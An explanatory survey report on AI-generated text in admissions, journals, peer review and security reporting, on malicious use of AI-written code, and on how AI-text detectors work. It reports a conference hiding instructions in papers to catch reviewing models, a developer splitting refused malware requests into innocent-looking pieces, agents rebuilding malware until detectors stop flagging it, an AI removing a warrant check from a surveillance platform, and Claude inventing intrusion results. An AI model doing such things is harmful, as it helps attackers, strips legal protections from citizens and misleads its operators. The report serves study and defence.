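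The admissions office did not use detectors, so any penalty for AI use had to come from readers' suspicions. To test those suspicions, the researchers gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them machine-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have identified the machine-written one about 70% of the time. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected were machine-written. After accounting for suspicion and quality, the researchers found no measurable difference in marks between essays written by a model and those written by people.

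This puts honest applicants at a disadvantage if their writing resembles a chatbot's. Of the essays that officers thought were machine-written, GPTZero classed about a third as human. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five officers, and one of them gave nearly every essay the same AI rating.

The signed statement did not prevent AI use. After seeing the early results, the programme overhauled its admissions process for the 2025 round, and Isley and colleagues left that round's decisions out of their analysis.

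### Scientific papers

Academic journals have a bigger problem with volume, because researchers can submit as many papers as they can write. At the management journal *Organization Science*, submissions were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. *More Versus Better*, by Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), attributes nearly all of the growth to papers with substantial machine-written text. The researchers, who are editors at the journal, used the detector Pangram to score the abstract of every paper submitted since 2021. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

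| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors handled about 32 papers in the highest group for every one they sent back for revision, compared with about 8 in the lowest. They screened out most of the weak papers before these reached reviewers, so the existing system worked, but only because editors did more unpaid work. Gartenberg and colleagues consider this unsustainable.

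When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant, so the table does not show that using a model makes a paper worse. More likely, the link arises because authors who rely heavily on models tend to submit weaker research. Incentives also seem to matter. Business schools that had responded most strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts later increased their AI-written submissions more than similar schools did.

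Editors can also tell less about a paper's quality from its prose. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) up to June 2024. Papers with more complex language were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one. The researchers warn that editors who can no longer judge by style may rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt unknown researchers.

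### Peer reviews

Peer reviewers use models too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that a detector classed more than 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as machine-generated. *Organization Science*'s *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that more than 30% of the journal's reviews showed some AI involvement. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily machine-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data, so the evidence in papers may get less scrutiny.

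ICLR responded by requiring authors and reviewers to disclose their use of models, and by rejecting papers with extensive undisclosed use. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026, tested two policies. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The conference assigned the policies at random among some of the papers and reviewers open to either (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

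To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model include two particular phrases in its output. Staff then checked every suspicious review by hand. They estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among about 53,000 reviews. The check caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own. The conference rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

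The check missed many more reviewers than it caught. It flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted using a model, and the survey excluded those who had already been caught. Under the looser policy, 36.5% of respondents admitted at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 reviewers and senior organisers answered, so these rates may not hold for everyone.

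The ban changed reviewers' behaviour. Among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written, compared with 35% among those assigned to the looser policy. But the policies made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the looser policy. When reviewers under both policies assessed the same paper, their average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 either way.

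This is reassuring about the choice between the two policies, but it is weaker evidence about machine-written reviews, because the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points. If scores in machine-written reviews were half a point higher than in human-written ones, the policies would differ by about 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06 points, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

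Models may be more useful for checking reviewers' work than for doing it. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025, in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews. Of these reviewers, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones more informative.

### Security reports

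The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, face a similar flood but can check what people send them. Because billions of devices contain curl, the project used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025 and early 2026, it received many machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Describing a flaw convincingly once took skill and time because it required reading the code closely. With a model, anyone hoping for a reward could produce a plausible report in minutes, but an expert still had to investigate it.

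Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies, according to the software news site LWN. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the rewards at the start of February 2026.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the false reports had almost disappeared by April. About 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed security flaw, a rate at least as high as in 2024, and many others identified ordinary bugs. Nearly every report still involved AI, and people were sending about twice as many as in 2025.

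Ending the rewards probably helped, since people could no longer hope to be paid for a false report. But better models may have mattered more. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain. This was an informal poll of people who happened to answer, so it is only suggestive.

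Maintainers of curl first received poor machine-written security reports, then a large number of good ones that they could not responsibly ignore. The project then announced that it would accept no security reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Unlike an admissions office, curl did not need effort as a signal, because a report that leads to a repair is valuable however little effort went into it. But the effort of writing reports had also limited how many arrived, and the maintainers lost that protection.

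### Deception, permitted help and second languages

An applicant who signs a promise not to use AI and then submits a chatbot's essay is deceiving the university, even if every fact in the essay is true. A person who reports a software flaw that a model made up gives the maintainers false information, but may believe the model and mean no harm. A researcher who uses a model to correct a paper's grammar, where the rules allow it, is neither deceiving anyone nor giving false information. An AI-text detector may flag both the essay and the corrected paper, so its result can't establish whether anyone was dishonest.

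The case for permitting help from models is strongest for people working in a second language. Most influential research appears in English, which takes them longer to write. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more papers after they started using models, and that the increases were largest among those likely to face this barrier. For researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the preprint archive. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the largest increase was 46%. Names are a crude guide to language, and researchers may have adopted models just as they were becoming more productive for other reasons.

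Whether the help gets papers accepted is less clear. At *Organization Science*, editors rejected papers without review much more often when all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language, and using AI did not narrow that gap. However, Gartenberg and colleagues observed only finished submissions, some of which might not have existed without a model's help. A model can also improve a paper's English without improving the research the editors were judging.

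Whether an institution should allow this help depends on what it wants to learn. A journal needs to know whether a study is sound, and fluent English was never good evidence of that, so it has little reason to forbid language correction. A university that wants to know how well an applicant writes unaided has lost useful evidence, and may need to assess writing in a setting it controls or rely more on other parts of the application.

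### The open web

No editor or admissions officer screens what people put on the web, so readers have to judge it for themselves. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web that the Common Crawl archive had taken since January 2019. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

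| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

The researchers ranked sites by how many other sites linked to them and how well linked those sites were. The two lowest of their six groups, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, account for about 79% of the increase. Many of their owners may just have asked a model to tidy up a page. The 24% therefore measures how far models have spread, not the share of spam or deception, though it would include both, along with fake news sites run for political ends.

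Detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of machine text caught − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose a detector flags 25% of English pages, catches 72% of machine text and has a false positive rate of 4.5%. The estimated share of machine-written pages is then (25 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 30%.

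Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages from before 2022, when they could assume that almost nobody was publishing machine text. They used collections of writing whose origin was known to measure how much machine text the detectors missed. They combined two detectors for pages with English and used one for the rest. Their statistical model allowed the error rates to vary, for example with a page's language, and carried the uncertainty through to the results. The resulting range for the overall share is 22.9% to 24.4%.

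The estimate for pages without English is less certain than its narrow published range suggests. The detector caught only 36% of the machine text in the non-English test collection. That text came from 2023 models and included no French, Spanish or Japanese. The true share is below 17% if the detector catches a larger fraction of the machine text on today's web pages, and above 17% if it catches a smaller one.

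A correction like this works for millions of pages because researchers can estimate and allow for errors in both directions, but it can't settle who wrote a particular text. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story. The organisers put the story under review, and the author denied using AI. The organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the dispute later that month.

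## What can malicious users do with generated code?

Malicious users can now have agents write attack software, test it and use it on several organisations at once, while a person chooses the targets and checks the results. Most of the attacks are familiar, but they now take fewer people and less time. Some of the most harmful software in the known cases was ordinary database and web programming, rather than attack software, for a state that spies on its citizens. Defenders use the same skills to find flaws, and now find them faster than maintainers can repair them.

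### Why code differs from prose

Code acts as soon as a computer runs it, whereas a fraudulent email does nothing until somebody reads it and responds. Code can also run on thousands of machines without further effort from its author. Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes over the computers it runs on. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to make it do something its makers never intended, such as giving an outsider access.

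Code is also much easier to test. A swindler learns whether an email works only by sending it to people, but a programmer can run a program privately, see what went wrong and fix it. An agent can repeat this cycle without help. If each attempt works with probability p, and one attempt's result doesn't affect the next, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, for example, each attempt independently had a 20% chance of producing a working program, ten attempts would produce at least one 89% of the time. An agent that learns from error messages can do better than this, and one that keeps making the same mistake will do worse.

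Generating code repeatedly helps malicious users only if something tests the results. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks software flaws, counted more than 14,000 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025. AI-generated code accounted for part of the growth in exploits, but much of that code did not work or was fake.

Some tests are also riskier or harder to run than others. Attackers can try an exploit privately on their own copy of a product, but a failed attempt on a victim's network may set off an alarm. Code that controls a physical object is even harder to test. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using several instances of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for weapons. The group could simulate flights on a computer, but when it fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and its members were asking Claude why within hours.

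### From answering questions to running an operation

At the simplest level, a model can explain things such as an error message or the structure of an unfamiliar system. It can also write a component that a person fits into a larger program or, with more work, build an entire tool. An agent can run an operation itself, deciding what to try next as the results come in.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's requests for finished malware. The developer instead asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone selling AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, as a service.

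*A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security company Sophos, places similar distinctions on a scale of autonomy. An attack is "AI-generated" if a person uses something a model wrote, "AI-augmented" if a model contributes while the attack is under way, and "AI-orchestrated" if an agent carries out the steps towards a goal set by a person. In one AI-augmented attack from 2025, malware aimed at Ukrainian government computers used an open-weight model to generate its next commands as it ran. The commands differed from one computer to another, which made it harder for defenders to predict the malware's behavior from its code.

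A model's autonomy mainly affects how many victims one person can attack and how quickly. More autonomy does not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) measured how common these uses were among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 aims, from scouting a target to damaging it. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions across the accounts, covering all 14 aims.

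| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers in a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these 832 users wanted help preparing an attack. Only 54 used Claude to move through a network they had already entered, a stage where attackers have to adapt to what they find.

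The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three things:

risk score = user's threat profile + model's contribution + actual or potential impact

Security specialists more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. Somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim would therefore score zero. Adding the parts gives that person a score above zero, but the score then measures how worrying a case is and can't be used to predict whether an attack will succeed.

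Moving through victims' networks was the technique most strongly associated with high risk. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Technical skill was a poor predictor, since its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28 and it accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was no better. The group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign scored 100 out of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model link the stages of an attack and act on its own decisions.

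This finding partly follows from how the score is calculated, because impact is one of the three components added together, and someone already moving through a victim's network has probably done some damage. The weak association with skill is more informative, because Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before testing that association.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Attempts to discover accounts inside a network became more common, while phishing became less common. The researchers acknowledge that some of the increase in risk may be due to Anthropic's investigators getting better at finding serious cases.

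A larger problem is that the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail for the researchers to classify. It excludes careful attackers and those running open-weight models on their own machines. Accounts with long, varied histories were probably easier to classify, which would raise the median number of techniques per person (16). We therefore can't infer from the 67.3% figure what share of criminals, or of Claude's users, use AI to write malware. But malware development was the most common specific use among a large group of known offenders, and few of them had yet handed over the later stages of an attack to AI.

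### Agents inside victims' networks

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available security-testing tools. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack.

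In one example, agents worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. At that ratio, one person could supervise about two dozen intrusions at once if the agents' reports were reliable. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

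By 2026, other groups were working in a similar way. A Russian-speaking operator and associates targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied entire mailboxes from drone-component makers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The American government has tied Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

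The group's main innovation was using agents to keep its malware from being detected. Security products recognise much malware by features of versions they have seen before. Once they recognise a tool, its makers have to spend time and money rebuilding it. The group's agents checked whether security products were flagging its tools, then changed and rebuilt any flagged tools until the warnings stopped. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could, at least in theory, now get past such detection faster than defenders can update it. The danger is greatest for defenders who rely on recognising particular files. Security teams can also look for suspicious behaviour that rebuilding a tool doesn't hide, such as an account suddenly exporting a whole mailbox.

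Criminals seeking money worked even faster. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. One of these suspects broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The suspect then collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which give access to an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

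Some of these criminals also stole victims' keys to AI services and used one key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. That victim paid for the computing, and the requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

A single French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist also built a search engine for the personal data stolen in these break-ins, which held tens of millions of records, and published it so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name. The search engine was fairly conventional software, but it made the data easy for others to use against individuals.

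### Surveillance as ordinary engineering

A national surveillance platform in Mali is an extreme example of harmful but conventional software. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on the platform, called Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption.

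Much of this work would look normal in another setting. Phone companies store call records, banks match customers against official registers, and delivery firms track locations on a map. A programmer who asks for help with any of these tasks usually has a legitimate purpose. The harm comes from combining the tasks, from who operates the system, and from the lack of legal limits on its use. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

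One of the most damaging changes was technically small. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The software then allowed intelligence officers to request a dossier without showing legal authority.

Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not shut down the platform, which was already running on local machines with local models. Closing an account cuts off an attacker who relies on a hosted agent during an intrusion, but it does not disable finished software.

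Two linked units associated with Iran's security agencies used Claude to build surveillance tools. One built a web interface for what is probably a government case-management system, in which each person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. The other built a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but it often agreed to write the surveillance software, since much of the programming could have been for an ordinary business.

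### Faster, cheaper or new?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had seen no new tactics in its cyber misuse cases and no sign that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. It found that the more than 40 networks of all kinds it had disrupted since February 2024 were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. One Chinese-speaking group wanted help writing phishing emails and debugging its tools. OpenAI judged the group technically competent but unsophisticated, and thought it was mainly looking for small gains in efficiency.

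Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign a month later. It differs from OpenAI's account partly because people used the two companies' products differently. In OpenAI's malware case, the developer took code from ChatGPT and ran it elsewhere, so OpenAI could not see what happened next. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands itself. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, while OpenAI described a general pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) still describes people combining AI with traditional tools and sometimes using several models in one operation.

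OpenAI's point about tactics has held up. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. They relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. But "incremental efficiency" no longer describes an intrusion in which agents do nearly all the work in a day and a half. When labour costs fall that far, smaller organisations become worth attacking, just as lower costs for conversation make more people worth defrauding.

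Anthropic makes a stronger claim about skill, which CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarises as AI removing the advantage that state-backed hackers had over lone criminals. The lone activist's campaign supports this, but another of Anthropic's main examples is less clear. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. But the students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. Their work is better evidence that AI increases what trained people can do than that it replaces training.

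It is also unclear how common such operations are. Sophos, writing after Anthropic's June 2026 study, still considered AI-orchestrated attacks rare in the wild. One provider's selected cases can't show how often these attacks happen, and victims may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent broke in.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that it is real. The most convincing evidence is a working exploit, which is also what an attacker wants. *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux* (Claessens, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and showed that they could exploit them to gain the highest level of control. The company also prepared repairs and has sent several hundred to Linux's developers for review, but an attacker with the same agents could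 have developed the exploits without preparing any repairs.

A request to find a flaw can look the same whoever makes it, so some providers vet security professionals before allowing the riskiest work. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Guru and colleagues describe the model as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic has used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Models' programming ability keeps improving, as measured by coding time horizons.

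Attackers have so far exploited few of the newly published flaws. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of about 66,000 recorded flaws for 2026, 46% above the original prediction. By mid-November the count had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Loupia cites VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of the flaws with AI's help.

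VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share fell because defenders and researchers published many more flaws, not because attackers exploited fewer. The Next Web reports that the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45%.

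VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so there is no sign that attackers exploit AI-found flaws more or less often than others. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, concluded that people had "overhyped" AI-assisted discovery relative to the evidence.

This is good evidence against an immediate wave of attacks using published AI discoveries, but weaker evidence about flaws that attackers find themselves. A criminal who discovers a flaw with a model has no reason to report it, so it won't appear among the 1,061. Exploitation can also begin months after publication or go unnoticed. Most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen login details, which a count of exploited flaws doesn't include.

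Defenders, meanwhile, have a growing backlog. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public record about five months after Project Glasswing began. It contained only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic claimed.

| Status in the public record | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
| Reported to maintainers, fix not confirmed | 2,096 |
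| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |

Anthropic explained that people have to check each finding before reporting it, and that this is the slowest step. Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher figure of 421 repairs, which Garrity could not reconcile with the record. Anthropic had updated the record only twice, in bulk, so some repairs may be missing from it. In the record, about ten reported findings had no confirmed repair for every one that was fixed.

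Some delay is normal, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But they have struggled with the volume of reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. They also have to work out which reports matter. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

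A false report can also spread well beyond the project it concerns. In July 2026, American and Dutch security agencies repeated a warning that gave a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, the maximum severity score of 10. An AI had invented the flaw, and SQLite's creator had to press for the warning to be withdrawn (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*).

Real flaws become more dangerous the longer they go unrepaired. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people had found at least some of them independently. A criminal with a similar model could likewise find flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

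## Can machine-written text be recognised after the fact?

The best commercial detectors now recognise most unedited machine prose and wrongly flag very few texts that people wrote alone. They are much worse at distinguishing text that a model drafted from text that a person wrote and a model polished. Many free detectors make far more mistakes, and a short poem or a few lines of code gives any detector little evidence to use. Where machine-written text is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more human-written texts than machine-written ones.

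### Measuring how predictable a text is

The first detectors of model-written text relied on language models' tendency to produce likely words. Such a detector runs a text through a language model, records the probability the model gives to each token in the text, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. A high average means the text is predictable, or low in perplexity, and the detector treats this as a sign of machine writing.

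A rank score uses each token's place in the model's list of candidates instead of its probability. In the earlier example of tea poured into a cup, mug, glass or bowl, "cup" has rank 1 and "mug" has rank 2. GLTR, a tool from 2019, showed readers how predictable each word of a text was. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this helped readers spot machine writing.

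Both scores can mistake human writing for machine text, because people write predictable text too. A person's plain summary of a familiar subject, for example, may score as machine-like. The scores may also miss machine text when the model was asked for something strange, because the words can look unlikely to a detector without the request.

DetectGPT, from 2023, tried to get round this by comparing a text with altered copies of itself. It works in three steps. It calculates the log-probability of the whole text, has another model replace a few words to make many slightly different copies, and calculates the average log-probability of the copies. The score is the difference:

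score = log p(text) − average log p(altered copies)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine-written paragraph has a log-probability of −200 and its altered copies average −230. The score is the difference, 30. A person's paragraph might have −260 and its copies −265, for a score of 5. A model has already chosen words to which it assigns high probability, so almost any change to its text lowers the probability, while changes to a person's text can raise or lower it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *AEyeDE*, describe this as measuring curvature, because the score shows how sharply probability falls around the text. A later version of the method, Fast-DetectGPT, avoids making and scoring all the copies.

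Binoculars, from 2024, uses two closely related models. It divides how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising the other model's predictions would be at the same points:

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

In the tea sentence, the expected surprise is 1.75 bits if both models give the probabilities used earlier. The word "cup" has a surprise of 1 bit, so its ratio is 1/1.75, or 0.57. "Bowl" has a surprise of 3 bits, so its ratio is 1.71. The actual detector averages the surprise and the expected surprise over the whole text before dividing, and treats low ratios as machine-like. A strange subject raises both averages, so it no longer makes a machine's text look human.

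### Learning from labelled examples

GPTZero and Pangram, two leading commercial detectors, are trained classifiers. Their developers collect texts by people and by models, label them, and train a neural network to tell them apart. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely category with a confidence level. Pangram has also released an open model, built on a small Llama model, that classifies English text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated.

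A classifier trained to separate human from machine text may instead learn some other difference between its examples. If most of the human examples are old novels and most of the machine examples are recent essays, it can do well by recognising old novels. Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The classifiers did well on texts from the collection they were trained on, but much worse on other kinds of writing and other models' output. The features that mattered most also differed between collections. These were simple classifiers, so commercial products trained on other data may not fail in the same way. But a high score on one collection is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on another.

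In their study of the web, Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's open model to flag 1% of human-written text in a test collection. But on web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests it was partly reacting to page templates. The company's paid detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.

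### Cut-offs and error rates

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which a text counts as machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that reach the cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that do.

Lowering a detector's cut-off catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. In a test that *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces, GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the cut-off and the share of machine text the detector caught at that cut-off.

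In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then sets each detector's cut-off to stay below the cap and compares how much machine text each detector catches. A university that might expel a student would choose a very low cap, while a website that only sends suspicious reviews to a moderator could accept a higher one.

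Researchers often use AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a cut-off. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But a detector with a good AUROC can still catch little machine text at the very low false positive rates needed when a flag could lead to punishment.

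### Why rare cheating produces false accusations

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. How much the university should trust a flag depends on what share of the essays are machine-written.

| | 10% machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
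| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 48% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second a flagged student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. If b is the share of essays that are machine-written, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

When cheating is rare, lowering the false positive rate F helps far more than raising the detection rate T. In the second column, a detector that caught every machine-written essay would still produce 99 false flags and 100 correct ones. Cutting F to 0.1% instead would leave about 10 false flags and 90 correct ones.

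The more often an honest writer's work is checked, the more likely it is to be falsely flagged at least once. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, states a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. At exactly 1%, a student who submits 20 honest essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁰), if the errors are independent. The admissions study by Isley and colleagues shows the same effect. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays from before ChatGPT, depending on the year, but it flagged 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants because each submitted at least five essays.

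In that study, machine-written essays later became common enough to make most flags believable. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the essays submitted in 2025. If it still wrongly flagged 0.3% of human essays, only about 1% of its flags were false. That is accurate enough to estimate how many essays were machine-written, but a wrongly flagged applicant could not prove the error from the score.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false positives if their mistakes are unrelated. On 1.77 million English-language and bilingual web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and the open Pangram model both flagged 5,278 pages (0.3%), close to the roughly 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement between these two therefore provided extra evidence. However, requiring agreement misses any machine text that either detector misses. Two products from the same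 company would add less, because the open Pangram model and Pangram 4 tended to miss the same machine-written texts.

### Why published error rates disagree

Several tests have found almost no false positives in the leading commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, CVs and restaurant reviews, and on matching versions written by four models. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine passages, depending on which model wrote them, and GPTZero missed between 0.3% and 2.9%. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, missed up to 37%. An older free classifier based on RoBERTa flagged nearly all the machine passages, but it also flagged 95% of the human ones.

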